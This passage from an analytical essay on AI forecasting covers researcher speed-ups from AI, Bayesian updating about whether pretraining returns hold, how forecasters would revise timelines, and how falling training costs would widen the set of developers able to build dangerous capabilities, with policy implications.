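Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt disagree about how much more productive researchers would have to become to double the rate of progress. In an informal poll with 130 responses, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company concluded that this less than doubled its overall rate of progress, and that doubling it would take about ten times as much uplift. Greenblatt thinks a fourfold speed-up of researchers gives about 1.75 times the progress.

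If progress rises as a power of researcher speed, Anthropic's figures imply an exponent of about 0.19 and Greenblatt's an exponent of about 0.40. To make progress 2.5 times as fast, researchers would have to work about nine times as fast by Greenblatt's estimate and about 120 times as fast by Anthropic's. The speedup needed would probably be higher than either estimate, because both assume that the company's compute for experiments keeps growing, and researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work.

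OpenAI says AI might produce a rush of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Its evidence is an analogy with mathematics, where its models suddenly began solving open problems. Checking a proof takes very little computation, though, while a pretraining idea may need testing in a large model because ideas that work in small models can fail in large ones. OpenAI accepts that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but adds that researchers have missed simple insights for years. A rush of such insights would quickly make today's measurements of returns to pretraining out of date.

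### How much one result should change a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change a belief. The odds of a hypothesis after a result equal its odds before the result multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a forecaster thinks returns to pretraining are equally likely to be holding or fading, and a developer then reports a large gain from a gigawatt run. The forecaster puts the probability of such a gain at 80% if returns are holding and 40% if they are fading, since even weak returns might add up over a very large run. The gain is twice as likely if returns are holding, so the odds that they are holding move from 1:1 to 2:1, and the forecaster's probability rises from 50% to 67%.

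Suppose the developer also improved its data and reinforcement learning, and that these changes alone had a 50% chance of producing the gain. The probability of the gain is then 90% if returns hold and 70% if they don't. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.29, and the probability that returns hold rises only to 56%.

| What else could explain the gain | Probability if returns hold | Probability if returns fade | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
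|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changed | 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 67% |
| Other changes, 50% likely to suffice | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 56% |
| Other changes, 80% likely to suffice | 96% | 88% | 1.09 | 52% |
| Nothing, and a controlled comparison isolates pretraining | 80% | 10% | 8.0 | 89% |

In the opening illustration, the wait was 2.6 years if returns hold and 5.1 years if each step adds half as much. If we weight these waits by their probabilities, raising the probability that returns hold to 67% shortens the expected wait by about five months, and raising it to 56% shortens it by about two. The update from the controlled comparison in the last row would shorten it by almost a year.

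Public evidence from real runs mostly resembles the middle rows. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of each other. Three of its four measures showed progress speeding up at about that time. The fourth showed no speedup. It allows models only five code submissions and no outside tools, and developers had perhaps not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task.

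A disappointing model is harder to explain away, at least on paper. With the same numbers, the probability of seeing no large gain is 20% if returns hold and 60% if they fade, so the probability that returns hold drops from 50% to 25%. Other improvements don't weaken this inference, because they must also have failed to produce a large gain. The chance that the developer botched the run does weaken it. If there was a 50% chance of a fault that would hide any gain, the probabilities of seeing no large gain become 60% and 80%, and the probability that returns hold drops only to 43%. If gw's account of OpenAI's two difficult years is right, outsiders who concluded from them that pretraining had stalled made the mistake of overlooking this possibility.

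### Later dates or more developers

The table shows what each group of forecasters would have to change under the four outcomes. The entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Outcome | Nesov and Epoch AI | Ord | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining keeps paying | Keep the forecast, including the slowdown when chip supply limits growth | Drop the premise of a stall and expect less slowing | Change little, since the model includes compute growth |
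| Post-training takes over | Move projected compute into reinforcement learning and expect smaller models | Expect slowing unless the 10,000-to-100 ratio improves | Change little while time horizons keep growing |
| Better algorithms take over | Expect progress to outrun compute | Recalculate the ratio for the new methods | Raise the rate of algorithmic progress |
| All returns fall | Expect smaller gains from each run, and perhaps smaller runs | Expect the slowdown to come early | Raise the effective compute needed and move dates back |

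A forecaster who learns only that pretraining returns are fading can't tell which of the last three rows applies, and the bottom two have opposite implications for policy. If all returns fall, powerful AI arrives later and remains expensive. If better algorithms compensate, it may arrive as early as originally forecast, and many more developers will be able to build it.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^27 FLOP to train today. At the prices implied by Magic's runs, training it costs $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion. If algorithms stop improving and chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, it will still cost $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion in two years. If algorithms instead become three times as efficient each year, it will cost about $280 million to $340 million, even before any fall in chip prices. If they become six times as efficient each year, it will cost $70 million to $90 million,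 which a well-funded start-up could afford.

In the expensive case, governments could use the extra years to develop on-chip meters and safety cases, and could wait for better evidence before imposing strict limits. In the cheap case, waiting would be a serious mistake, because each year would add developers whom a compute threshold cannot cover. Governments would need to protect the best training methods from theft, test small models for dangerous abilities, and prepare hospitals, banks and software companies for attackers who have such models.

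For each milestone, forecasters could publish the expected date and the number of developers who could afford to reach it within a year of the first developer to do so. They could also say beforehand which result would change each estimate. If a small model matched last year's largest on unseen tasks without training on the larger model's outputs, forecasters should raise the number of developers and either keep the date or move it earlier. If a controlled set of runs showed that bigger models, more reinforcement learning and new recipes all added little, they should move the date later.
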